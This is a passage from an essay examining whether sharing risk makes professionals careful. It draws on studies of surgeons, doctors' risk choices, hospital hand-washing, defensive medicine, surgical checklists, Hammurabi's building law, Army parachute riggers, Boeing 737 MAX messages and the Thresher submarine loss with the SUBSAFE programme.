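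Making surgeons share their patients' fate would be a mistake. Suppose a patient has an 80 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 20 per cent chance with it, and the law puts surgeons to death whenever a patient dies in their hands. Operating cuts the patient's risk by 60 percentage points but exposes the surgeon to a 20 per cent risk of death, which the surgeon could avoid by refusing. A surgeon would then operate only if they valued the patient's life at more than a third of their own. Without such a law, even slight concern for the patient favours operating. Pilots don't face this problem because passengers are safe on the ground if the pilot refuses to take off, whereas a surgeon's patient may already be in danger and stays in danger if the surgeon refuses to operate.

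### Putting doctors in the patient's place

Researchers can study the effect of shared fate by asking doctors to imagine having a patient's illness. *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* (2015) reports an experiment with 254 orthopaedic, trauma and plastic surgeons, about a third of those invited. Each surgeon read 21 fictional cases of hand and arm problems, such as a broken wrist, for which surgery was optional. Half of the surgeons, picked at random, decided as if they had the problem themselves, while the other half advised a patient of their own age and sex.

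Surgeons chose an operation for themselves in 38.5 per cent of cases and recommended one for a patient in 44.2 per cent, a gap of 5.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 9). They were also slightly more confident when deciding for themselves, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5 when deciding for a patient.

Moral hazard may not explain why the surgeons chose surgery more readily for others than for themselves. Nobody earned a fee from these fictional patients, and surgeons have a special reason to think differently about their own hands, because they need them for work. The patient in the experiment had the surgeon's age and sex but not necessarily the surgeon's job. *The Healer's Wound*, an article on surgeons who become patients, describes nine who had operations on broken hands or wrists. How well they recovered depended partly on how central the hand was to their careers.

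The gap is also small next to the differences among surgeons. Within each group, the share of cases in which a surgeon chose to operate had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Gunaratnam and Bernstein (2018), in *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making*, asked nine neurosurgeons how they would approach the same case and got six different answers. Six orthopaedic surgeons gave six different answers about another case. Surgeons said they usually picked the procedure they were most comfortable with, as long as its results were as good as the alternatives'. A patient's treatment probably depends more on which surgeon they see than on whether that surgeon imagines being the patient.

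Ubel and colleagues (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, gave American primary care doctors choices in which the better chance of survival came with a risk of unpleasant side effects. In one scenario, 242 doctors considered two operations for colon cancer that each cured 80 per cent of patients. More patients died after the first, but the second left a few with problems such as chronic diarrhoea or a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. Of the doctors choosing for themselves, 37.8 per cent preferred the operation with more deaths, while 24.5 per cent of those advising a patient recommended it.

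Another 698 doctors considered a treatment for a new strain of bird flu. The risks below are per 100 infected people and are based on Live Science's *Doctors' Advice to Patients Differs From Advice to Selves*.

| Outcome | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 6 |
| Permanent paralysis | 0 | 4 |
| At least a week in hospital | 30 | 15 |

Ten people in 100 die or are paralysed with or without the treatment. The treatment replaces four deaths with four cases of paralysis and halves the number of long hospital stays. Judged by these outcomes alone, refusing it makes sense only for someone who thinks paralysis is worse than death. Yet 62.9 per cent of doctors refused it for themselves, and 48.5 per cent advised a patient to refuse it.

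The researchers suggested that doctors may be biased against treatments that themselves cause harm, and would rather the harm came from the disease. Live Science describes this as a bias in the advice doctors give, but more doctors refused the treatment when choosing for themselves, so the bias was apparently stronger in those choices. The researchers also noted that doctors choosing for themselves don't have to justify the decision to anyone.

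Both experiments show how doctors weigh death against disability, but they provide little evidence of how hard doctors would try to do an operation well. In the accident model, care takes effort from the decision-maker and makes other people safer, whereas in these choices the patient gets both the benefits and the side effects. We also can't tell from either experiment whether doctors are more careful with their own lives or with their patients', because "more careful" has no single meaning here. For themselves, doctors chose less surgery in one experiment and a higher risk of death in the other, and someone who accepts a greater chance of dying to avoid a colostomy may have thought about it very carefully.

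Shared fate works best when everybody wants the same outcome. Everyone on an airliner normally wants it to land safely, so pilots who protect themselves also protect their passengers. But two people with the same cancer may reasonably want different operations. If doctors always recommended what they would choose for themselves, they would be imposing their own preferences on patients. In the colon cancer scenario, they would have recommended the deadlier operation more often.

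Imagining an illness may also be a poor substitute for having one. *The Healer's Wound* cites a study in which doctors who had been ill themselves scored higher on a test of empathy. The published report did not give the size of the difference, and higher empathy does not necessarily mean better treatment.

### Risky choices for other people

Reviews of psychology experiments disagree about whether people take more risks for others than for themselves. Pavel Atanasov combined 18 studies with 4,784 participants and found people slightly more cautious on behalf of others, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). The average difference was 0.15 standard deviations, but it was 0.33 when people could lose something and close to zero when they could only gain.

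Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found that people took more risk for others than for themselves, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. But in the studies they reviewed that used hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, people were more cautious for others, by 0.66 to 0.78 standard deviations. Both figures come from Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*.

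Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, covered 49 studies with 7,576 participants. On average, people took similar risks for themselves and for others, but the effect varied with the kind of decision. People took more risks for themselves than for others in medical decisions, and fewer in decisions about personal relationships. With money, they took more risks for themselves when the experimenter described the outcomes as losses, and fewer when the choice was about gains.

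The medical result agrees with Ubel and colleagues' study, in which doctors accepted a higher risk of death for themselves than for patients. The experiment with hand and arm cases is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear whether optional surgery is riskier than leaving the problem alone.

Most of this research used students or other members of the public, who seldom make serious decisions for strangers. Mayiwar therefore ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Participants chose between a safe option and a gamble, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Their choices for themselves did not differ consistently from their choices for others.

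These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Each of the first three had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.36 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the fourth only if it was at least 0.25. The hospital leaders were also deciding about redundancies, not treatment. Still, neither Mayiwar's results nor the reviews give a general reason to expect people to be reckless when they are not at risk themselves. It is harder to say how they act when protecting someone else is inconvenient.

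### Washing hands

Hand-washing is a better test of care than the choice of a treatment, because it takes staff time and effort and much of the benefit goes to patients. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made staff at the Vienna General Hospital wash their hands, and the death rate from childbed fever fell from 18.3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Hospital staff still often fail to clean their hands when they should. Erasmus and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines in hospital care*, reviewed 96 studies, most of them in intensive care, and found that staff typically did so on 40 per cent of the required occasions. The median was 21 per cent before touching a patient and 47 per cent afterwards. The gap was largest among doctors, at 13 per cent before and 43 per cent after, while nurses were at 46 and 53 per cent.

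Many staff, and doctors especially, seem to take more trouble to wash their hands after seeing a patient, which protects the staff, than before, which protects the patient. But washing afterwards also protects the next patient, so it isn't purely selfish. The studies were also of poor quality, according to the review itself.

Staff also washed more after dirty tasks, which suggests that the feeling of dirty hands is part of the reason they wash. People want to wash hands that feel dirty, whether or not they are thinking about infection. Hands that have picked up bacteria from one patient may feel clean, so the doctor may feel no urge to wash them before touching the next.

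Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested whether reminding hospital staff of their own safety works better than reminding them of patients' safety. They put signs, assigned at random, above 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One sign said "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients", and a third said only "Gel in, wash out." Cleaners weighed the contents to measure how much staff used in the two weeks before and after the signs went up.

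Nine months later, Grant and Hofmann tested the first two signs in eight units of the same hospital. They paired units that treated similar kinds of patients and gave each unit in a pair a different sign. Observers with nursing qualifications secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching patients.

| Sign | Soap or gel used, before and after the sign | Observed compliance, before and after the sign |
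|---|---|---|
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2% → 40.1% | Not tested |
| Risk to "you" | 35.5% → 34.0% | 80.0% → 79.7% |
| Risk to "patients" | 37.3% → 54.2% | 80.7% → 89.2% |

The sign about patients raised soap and gel use by almost half, while the sign about staff had no detectable effect. Grant and Hofmann attribute this to an "illusion of invulnerability". Health workers are exposed to germs every day and seldom fall ill, so they think, as Grant put it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Patients’ Health Motivates Workers To Wash Their Hands*, "If I don't wash my hands, I'll be okay."

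The dispenser experiment is the stronger of the two. In the second experiment, compliance rose by 8.8 percentage points more with the patient sign than with the staff sign. With so few observations, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points, so this result is not convincing by itself. Doctors' compliance rose from 72 to 93 per cent with the patient sign and from 73 to 88 per cent with the staff sign, with each percentage based on fewer than 30 observations.

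Staff may also have responded to the number of people at risk rather than to who they were, since "you" refers to one person and "patients" to many. Both experiments ended only two weeks after the signs went up, and the effects of hand-washing campaigns often fade.

Staff wash more when they themselves benefit, yet reminding them of that benefit has no effect. The explanation may be that the review measures what staff already do, while the research on signs measures what a reminder adds. A nurse who has just cleaned a wound already wants to wash her hands and doesn't need a sign. Staff are more likely to forget before touching a patient, when their hands feel clean and their own health isn't at stake, so a sign about patients gives them a reason to wash.

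If so, the patient sign should have increased handwashing mainly before contact with a patient. Grant and Hofmann counted washing before and after contact together, so their results can't confirm this. Repeating the second experiment with separate counts would show whether it did.

The signs didn't change anyone's actual risk, and staff who read about their own danger apparently didn't believe in it enough for it to work as an incentive.

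### The threat of a lawsuit

The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors something to lose when a patient comes to harm. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied what happens without that threat by using a rule in the US military's health system. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but they can if the treatment was at a civilian one. Their families and retired personnel can sue in either case.

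Comparing soldiers in military hospitals with soldiers in civilian ones would not be enough, because the two kinds of hospital differ in other ways. Frakes and Gruber used the patients who could always sue to measure those other differences and subtracted them:

effect of immunity = (soldiers in military hospitals − soldiers in civilian hospitals) − (others in military hospitals − others in civilian hospitals).

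They also studied the closure of military hospitals, which moved many soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

Both methods showed that spending on patients' hospital care was about 5 per cent lower when they could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, adds that these patients had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, but don't regard this as conclusive.

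If the extra tests did patients no good, the doctors who ordered them were mainly protecting themselves. A doctor can lower the risk of losing a lawsuit either by preventing harm or by collecting evidence that they weren't to blame for it. A pilot has only the first option, because such evidence doesn't protect anyone from injury in a crash.

The result may not hold everywhere. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may gain less by ordering tests. Doctors in military hospitals also treat families who can sue, and may treat soldiers the same way out of habit. In that case, abolishing lawsuits altogether would have a larger effect than the 5 per cent suggests.

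Surveys of surgeons suggest the same. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of American neurosurgeons, 72 per cent said they ordered scans solely to protect themselves. Such scans waste money, but defensive medicine can also deny patients the treatment they need. According to *Health Transformation Project and Defensive Medicine Practice among Neurosurgeons in Turkey*, most neurosurgeons there avoid high-risk operations. A surgeon who shared the patient's fate would also have a self-protective reason to refuse these operations, but in these surveys the prospect of a lawsuit alone was apparently enough to make surgeons practise defensively.

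Doctors also protect their reputations. *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* cites a review from Europe, where, according to the paper, doctors are not financially liable for malpractice. They still practised defensively because they feared bad publicity, dissatisfied patients or missing a serious illness. Military doctors may well have had the same fears, so the American results show the effect of removing lawsuits, not the effect of giving doctors nothing to lose.

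Doctors also misjudge their legal risk. Katz (2019), in a review also called *Defensive Medicine*, reports that physicians overestimate their own risk of a malpractice claim, and that their fears have little to do with how strict their state's law is. Health workers thus seem to worry too much about lawsuits and too little about infection. Changing either risk might not change their behaviour much unless they noticed the change.

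### Checklists and case reviews

Hospitals also try to make surgery safer with procedures that don't depend on what the surgeon stands to lose. At morbidity and mortality rounds, which are regular meetings about complications and deaths, surgeons learn from each other's bad results. Surgeons can describe their mistakes to colleagues because they survive them, unlike a pilot killed in a crash. All 32 surgeons whom Gunaratnam and Bernstein interviewed in Toronto thought that these meetings led to better decisions, but their opinion is not evidence that fewer patients die.

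Researchers have tested the surgical checklist much more thoroughly. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team goes through at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist's introduction with 3,955 treated afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

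The study found that deaths roughly halved, but it had no control group, so anything else that improved in those hospitals during the year would have made the checklist look more effective. The percentages also correspond to only about 56 deaths before the checklist was introduced and 32 after.

A much larger study found little change. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) looked at 101 hospitals that adopted checklists between 2008 and 2010, most of them using a Canadian version. It compared 109,341 operations in a three-month period before adoption with 106,370 in a three-month period afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

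This result rules out anything like a halving of deaths in Ontario, but the checklist may still have helped. The odds of death were 9 per cent lower after adoption, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. If the measured fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in those three months, which would be well worth the few minutes a checklist takes.

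Another possibility is that many teams did not use the checklist properly. The province made hospitals publish how often they used it, and almost all the large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 per cent. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted such self-reported figures (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). The reports also covered the first half of 2013, about two years or more after the operations in the study.

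Poor training is a less complete explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with some special programme or education, though this may have been very brief. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies with results as good as the original study's had combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety system.

Randomised trials have been more favourable to the checklist than the Ontario study, but they have serious flaws. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes a trial of 700 patients in India in which the checklist reduced deaths. The surgical teams knew which patients were in the checklist group and could have treated them differently in other ways. In a trial of 4,475 operations in two Norwegian hospitals, complications fell. But the researchers left out a quarter of the operations that were meant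 to use the checklist, because the teams had not followed it, and those may have been the most difficult or hurried ones.

Results from Scotland are more encouraging. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a study of more than five million hospital admissions there linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better general hospital care is unlikely to explain the whole fall. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the study doesn't show how much the checklist contributed on its own.

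The evidence suggests that a checklist can save lives when teams use it seriously, but probably far fewer than the first study implied. It addresses a different problem than a personal stake does. A surgeon who forgets to ask about an allergy is not weighing the patient's life against the effort of asking, and fear for their own life might not remind them. A checklist makes forgetting less likely if the team stops and asks the question. But anyone can tick a box without asking, so the checklist still relies on people who care about the patient when nobody is checking.

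## Builders and parachute packers who had to trust their own work

A builder can live in the house and a parachute packer can jump with the parachute, though a surgeon can't undergo the patient's operation. Several reported rules and customs expose makers to the risks of their own work in this way, though at least one of them probably never existed. Makers share the risk less directly than pilots do, because they finish their work before anyone finds out whether it was good.

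### Hammurabi's builder

In Hammurabi's code, as translated in Mount Royal University's *Building Codes Where Strict In 1772 BCE* (2014), the penalty for a builder who does not make a house firm depends on what its collapse destroys. If the owner dies, "that builder shall be put to death". If the owner's son dies, the builder's son is put to death. If a slave dies, the builder must provide a slave of equal value. He must also replace any destroyed property and rebuild the house at his own expense.

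The code does not impose shared fate, because the builder need not be in the house when it falls, though Taleb presents it as an early model of skin in the game. Its penalty works only if someone finds the builder, blames the right person and carries out the sentence. A collapse harms people without any of these steps, but only those who are there, whereas the law could reach a builder who had not set foot in the house for years.

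The clause about sons exposes the builder's son to the victim's fate, though the son had no part in building the house. It gives the builder an incentive to be careful only as far as he loves his son, and it is plainly unjust.

Historians doubt that judges applied Hammurabi's code as written. Live Science's *Code of Hammurabi* quotes the historian Marc Van De Mieroop as saying that the many surviving court cases from Hammurabi's reign and afterwards never cite a collection of laws as the basis for a decision. The historian Amanda Podany makes a similar point in an article by Kiger for the History Channel's website. Builders might have feared the penalty anyway, but nobody has a count of collapsed Babylonian houses from before and after the code, so we don't know whether the threat made houses safer.

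If courts did enforce the law, it would also have given customers some reassurance about anyone willing to build, because a builder who knew his houses were weak would have done better to find another trade. It would not have helped them choose among the remaining builders, who all faced the same law.

### The engineer under the arch

The popular story that a Roman engineer stood under his arch while workers hoisted the last stone into place has no known ancient source. It circulates as a quotation from a modern speaker, Michael Armstrong. If it were true, an engineer whose arch failed would have been hurt by the collapse itself, without a court having to punish him.

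The Roman architect Vitruvius doesn't mention such a custom in his treatise on building, from the first century BC, though he might have been expected to. He does praise a law of the Greek city of Ephesus that made architects of public works pay out of their own property if the cost ran more than a quarter over their estimate, and he wishes Rome had the same law. His silence doesn't disprove the story about arches, but it gives no reason to believe it.

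The custom would also have been a weak test. Roman builders laid the stones of an arch over a wooden frame, which held them up until the last one was in. The more dangerous moment came when workers removed the frame, and an arch that survived this could still fail years later if its foundations moved.

If an arch is meant to stand for 30 years and is equally likely to fall on any day, an engineer who spends one day under it bears about 1/11,000 of the risk. If engineers were executed after only one collapse in 100, the engineer would have about 110 times as much reason to take care. New structures are more likely to fail early, which narrows the gap, but standing under an arch for a day is still a poor substitute for lasting liability.

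### The packer's jump

The US Army requires its parachute packers, called riggers, to be prepared to jump with one of their own packs at any time, as European Stars and Stripes (1968) reported from a unit in Germany. In a pledge reproduced by Capewell, a supplier of parachute equipment, riggers promise to "stand ready to jump with any parachute which I have certified". Estrada describes a broader tradition in *Spartan riggers ready for success*, under which a rigger must be ready to jump any parachute packed by any rigger.

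The Army adds other safeguards to this rule. Witte's *Army Parachute Riggers Strive for Safe Landings* describes a reserve unit in Georgia. Its riggers have completed an 11-week course that ends with a jump on a parachute they packed themselves. Each parachute goes through 13 checks, which take place before, during and after packing and again at the airfield. Each parachute also carries the names of its packer and inspectors. Riggers must jump at least once every three months to be allowed to pack or inspect.

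Because the names identify who can be punished later, riggers risk a penalty as well as physical harm. A soldier at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Alaska said the Army holds a rigger liable for a faulty parachute and considers it attempted murder. That is probably an exaggeration, since attempted murder normally requires intent to kill, but a rigger who believes it has a strong reason to be careful.

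The incentive added by the jump itself depends on which parachute the rigger uses. One of the riggers in Georgia said they pack 15 a day when there is work. At that rate, 50 days of packing in a quarter would produce 750 parachutes. If the rigger makes the minimum of one jump, with a parachute picked at random from those 750, each parachute has a 1 in 750 chance of being the one the rigger uses.

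In the formula S = s + λN, the rigger's own stake in each parachute, s, is therefore 1/750 of a life, and N is about 1, because one soldier will use the parachute if the rigger doesn't. A rigger who values that soldier's life at only a hundredth of their own (λ = 0.01) has over seven times as much reason to take care for the soldier's sake as for their own. In the pledge that Capewell reproduces, riggers also promise to remember that other people value their lives as much as riggers value their own.

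The incentive is weaker still if riggers know in advance which parachute they will use, because they can pack that one perfectly and hurry the other 749. *Riggers practice parachute packing quality control* (Carter, 2011) describes a Texas unit whose riggers spent the days before their quarterly jump packing the parachutes they were going to use. Such a jump shows only that riggers can pack a parachute properly when they know they will use it.

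A 2003 U.S. Army manual includes a task called "Perform a Personnel Jump to Check Rigger Proficiency", but the task grades how the soldier leaves the aircraft, controls the parachute and lands. Its conditions include a parachute but don't require the soldier to have packed it. The 1968 newspaper report also describes the quarterly jumps as part of staying qualified as a parachutist. The Army seems to want the jumps to keep riggers qualified as parachutists as well as to check their packing.

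The jump may be more useful as a signal. Paratroopers can't look inside a packed parachute without undoing it, so they have to trust the people who packed it. A rigger in the Texas unit asked why any other soldier should use his parachute "if I'm not willing to jump my own chute". His willingness shows that he trusts his packing, but not that he packed it correctly. Builders have died in their own vessels because they were confident and wrong. The signal is also weaker because a rigger who refuses to jump loses the right to pack, so even one with doubts has a reason to jump.

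### How often packing kills

Bad packing has caused few recent deaths among Army parachutists. Brown and Brown (2016), in *An Analysis of the U.S. Army's T-11 Advanced Tactical Parachute System*, list nine deaths between 2010 and 2016 that involved the T-11 parachute or its reserve. Investigators had established a cause for eight, and improper packing caused only one. In that case, at Fort Bragg in 2011, debris left in the parachute kept it from inflating fully. The other causes included high winds, a weak exit from the aircraft and a loose rucksack that struck another soldier's parachute.

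*U.S. Army parachute mishap fatalities* (Johnson, Gaydos and colleagues, 2019) reviews 13 deaths from 2010 to 2015, probably including some of the same cases. Of the causes that investigators recorded, 11 per cent were parachute malfunctions, which may not be the packer's fault, and 33 per cent were bad exits or body positions. The researchers did not have the total number of jumps, so they could not calculate a failure rate.

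These figures are reassuring about the Army's system as a whole, but they can't show how much the riggers' own jumps contribute, because all Army riggers work under the same rule and inspections. Comparing them with riggers who never jump would help. American civilian riggers can qualify without jumping, but they mostly pack different parachutes for different users.

The effect of a better parachute is much easier to measure. Brown and Brown cite a study of 131,747 jumps in which the older T-10 caused 9.1 injuries per 1,000 jumps and the T-11, which has a larger canopy and comes down more slowly, caused 5.2. The T-11's riggers had no more at stake than before, and their job had, if anything, become harder. In trials they took an average of 21 minutes to pack a T-11, four more than the Army had specified, and in 2015 a senior commander asked for a simpler packing procedure. Unlike a larger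 stake, a simpler procedure would make each minute of care more effective.

### The wartime story

A much more dramatic claim for the benefit of making packers jump comes from a Second World War story. In one version, from Unbound's *Chute to kill*, a blog post promoting a book, one American parachute in 20 "allegedly" failed in some way. The Army then reportedly made packers and inspectors jump regularly with randomly chosen parachutes, and packing quality rose to 100 per cent and stayed there.

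The post doesn't include a unit, a date or a count of failures. Its only evidence is a quotation in Stars and Stripes from a non-commissioned officer, who said that monthly jumps were "a pretty good way to keep them honest on the tables". The quotation may well be genuine, and it would show that some packers jumped, but not how many parachutes failed before or afterwards.

The early history of the Army's parachute troops doesn't fit the story either. After a visit to their first battalion, International Photographer (1941) reported that the men packed their own parachutes and that each treated his packing as "his life insurance". DVIDS's *Parachute riggers establish readiness one parachute at a time* also says that each paratrooper was responsible for his own packing during the war. The packer and the jumper were then the same person, so a new rule would have had no careless packers on the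 ground to reform.

The magazine reported more than 3,000 successful jumps by the battalion. At a failure rate of one in 20, about 150 other jumps would have failed, which would have been hard to overlook in a unit of some 500 men. The magazine didn't report how many jumps had failed, and specialist packers took over the work later, so an episode like the one in the story could still have happened somewhere. But no known record supports the failure rate or its sudden disappearance.

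When the Army gave the packing to specialists, the packer's own stake in each parachute fell from a whole life to about 1/750 of one. No resulting disaster is on record, though one would be expected if personal danger were the main source of careful packing. Perhaps this is because the specialists had more practice and Army inspectors checked their work.

### "Would you put your family on it?"

In February 2018, two Boeing employees informally raised the rigger's question of whether you would use the product yourself. They were messaging about the flight simulators in which airline pilots would train for the new 737 MAX, and one asked, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't." The other answered no. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing released the messages in January 2020.

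Investigators found that in both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The employees were complaining about the simulators and doubted that pilots trained on them would be ready to fly the aircraft. The question about a family revealed their worry, but they had not predicted the software fault.

Leland and Pyle's entrepreneur has to tie up real money to send a signal, whereas anyone can say that they would keep their family off an aircraft, and colleagues exaggerate when they are annoyed. But the two who wrote these messages were not trying to impress customers or a regulator, so they had little reason to hide what they thought. Passengers would have found the messages useful, but could not read them until it was too late.

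In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, wrote to the head of the programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He worried that tired workers under pressure to catch up would make mistakes, and he recommended stopping production until the factory had recovered. Although he had told someone with the power to stop production, it continued, and he could not stop it himself. His concern was about the factory, not the software, so a pause might not have prevented the crashes.

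An Army rigger who refuses to jump isn't allowed to pack parachutes, so the refusal has an immediate effect. At Boeing, people could privately be unwilling to fly on the company's aircraft, and it would still leave the factory.

The incentive was also weak, even for employees who did fly on the MAX, because the two crashes happened among several hundred thousand flights. A family that flew on the aircraft every month for years would almost certainly have come to no harm.

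### Many makers, one product

Hammurabi's law deals with one builder and one house. Thousands of people work on an airliner. Even if they all flew on it, sharing the risk would do less to make them careful, because each would be risking their life but could reduce only a small part of the danger.

The earlier accident model shows how much this matters. The illustrative risk is again 1 in 1,000 if nobody takes care, now divided equally among the parts of an aircraft, with one engineer responsible for each part. Every engineer will fly on the aircraft once, not necessarily with the others, and 300 other people will be on board.

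| Number of engineers | Total risk if each counts only their own life | Total risk if each counts 301 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 301 million |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 301,000 |

With 1,000 engineers, each part starts with a risk of one in a million. In this example, that is exactly the level at which selfish engineers stop taking care, so the aircraft keeps all of its original risk. Engineers who consider the risk to everybody on their flight still take care, but they also leave more risk when there are more of them, because each unit of effort protects against less.

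In the model, every fault belongs to one engineer, but real faults often result from several people's decisions combined. On the 737 MAX, the software relied on a single sensor, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction within seconds, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the software. Someone responsible for only one of these choices could have thought it reasonable and boarded the aircraft without worry. An engineer's willingness to fly therefore gives passengers evidence mostly about that engineer's own work.

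It is also hard to punish the right person after an airliner fails. A parachute carries the names of the few people who packed and inspected it, but a court would struggle to divide the blame for an airliner among the thousands who worked on it. A personal stake has more effect on someone who oversees the whole design and can stop it, because that person's care reduces much more of the risk. But that person still depends on people like the two who were worried about the simulators to report faults.

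## Thresher and Titan: two vessels lost with their builders aboard

The American nuclear submarine USS Thresher imploded in 1963 with staff from its shipyard aboard. Sixty years later, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, piloted by the head of the company that built it. A parachute packer may never use the one bad parachute among hundreds, but these people were inside the vessel when it failed. Hardly anyone aboard Thresher could have fixed what was wrong, whereas Titan's pilot could have cancelled the dive but did not think he needed to.

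### The loss of Thresher

Thresher was the first of a class that could dive deeper than earlier American submarines. After about nine months of repairs at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, which had built it, it left for sea trials on 9 April 1963. The next morning it began a deep dive 220 miles off Massachusetts, with a rescue ship, the Skylark, on the surface nearby. It sank, and all 129 people aboard died. According to the U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020), they were 112 crew members and 17 shipyard personnel, though a few of the 17 worked for equipment contractors.

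A submarine in trouble at depth can return to the surface either by using its propeller or by blowing compressed air into its ballast tanks, which pushes out water and makes the vessel lighter. Thresher lost its main propulsion, and blowing the tanks did not save it.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the water had damaged electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. *57-years later*, a U.S. Naval Institute blog post about the released record, gives the inquiry's timeline. The crew may have been blowing the ballast tanks from just before 09:09 until just after 09:11. At 09:11 the pumps that cool the reactor apparently stopped, and the reactor shut down. The standard recovery procedure then cut off steam to the engine room, leaving the propeller without its main source of power. The crew told the Skylark that they had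 a minor difficulty and were trying to blow the tanks. The hull imploded about seven minutes after the pumps stopped. Tests on a sister submarine later showed that ice could form in the air lines and block the air needed to blow the tanks.

Some experts doubt that a burst pipe came first. *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, an analysis of underwater sound recordings, concludes that an electrical failure did. On this account, power to the pumps was unstable for two minutes and failed at 09:11. If the crew was blowing ballast before then, they already knew something was wrong, but it could have been either a leak or the unstable power.

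Thresher's pipes were certainly suspect. Its critical systems had 3,326 large silver-brazed joints, where a silver alloy held the pipes together. Such a joint can look sound from outside even when the alloy has filled only part of the gap. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on whether Thresher was ready for sea, the yard tested every joint it had taken apart but only 145 of those it had not worked on, and 14 per cent of those 145 failed. At that rate, more than 450 of the 3,326 joints would have been substandard. A substandard joint isn't necessarily about to burst, and the article argues that the joints may have leaked badly but did not cause major flooding.

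The 17 men from the yard had as much to lose as the crew, but that did not let them see inside an untested joint. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the people aboard had no reason to suspect that the submarine was unseaworthy. Another U.S. Naval Institute article argues that Navy engineers and senior officers did know that the air system was too weak to bring a flooding Thresher up from near its maximum depth. If the crew had known this too, they would have been more frightened, but they could not have fitted a stronger system at sea.

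### Rickover on sea trials

The article lists Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, among those who knew. He is also the best-known example of an official who chose to share the risk, riding on the first sea trials of almost every new nuclear submarine.

Rickover's rides differed from a parachute packer's jump because he had authority over the whole reactor plant and could refuse to accept it. His care could therefore reduce much more of the danger than one shipyard worker's could. But he usually rode on a submarine only when it was new, while its crews went on diving in it for decades. He was not aboard Thresher when it sank after an overhaul.

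Rickover's technical rules protected crews on every dive. After a faulty silver-brazed joint caused a one-inch pipe to fail in an earlier incident, he required welded joints in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater and in any pipe that passed through the reactor compartment, even if the pipe was not his responsibility. The rest of the submarine kept its brazed joints. Expecting to go on the trials may have made Rickover stricter, but he was just as demanding about reactors on land, so it is hard to say how much difference this made.

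Rickover's presence did not always make a trial safer, either. In 1981, at the age of 81, he was directing a test on the new submarine USS La Jolla when the vessel went out of control and descended below its intended depth. The crew regained control, and John Lehman, the Navy secretary, blamed Rickover's handling of the test.

### How SUBSAFE works

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent another loss like Thresher's. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out, such as the hull and seawater pipes, and the systems the crew would need to surface a flooding submarine. It leaves out most other equipment, and Rickover's organisation remained responsible for the reactor.

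For a joint in a seawater pipe, the programme first requires engineers to approve the design. The yard then needs records that trace the metal back to tests of its composition and strength, show who made the joint and whether they were qualified, and give the results of the inspections and pressure tests. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observation, measurement or testing that somebody else can check. A welder's good reputation does not count as evidence, and neither does a willingness to go on the trial. If a record is missing, the yard has to test the joint again, replace it or get the engineers to approve an exception.

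The joint can lose its certified status later. Before anyone opens a certified system for repair, they must list on a form what they will disturb. The system regains its status only after they have recorded the work and the new tests. This matters in a case like Thresher's, where repair crews had just spent months working on the submarine.

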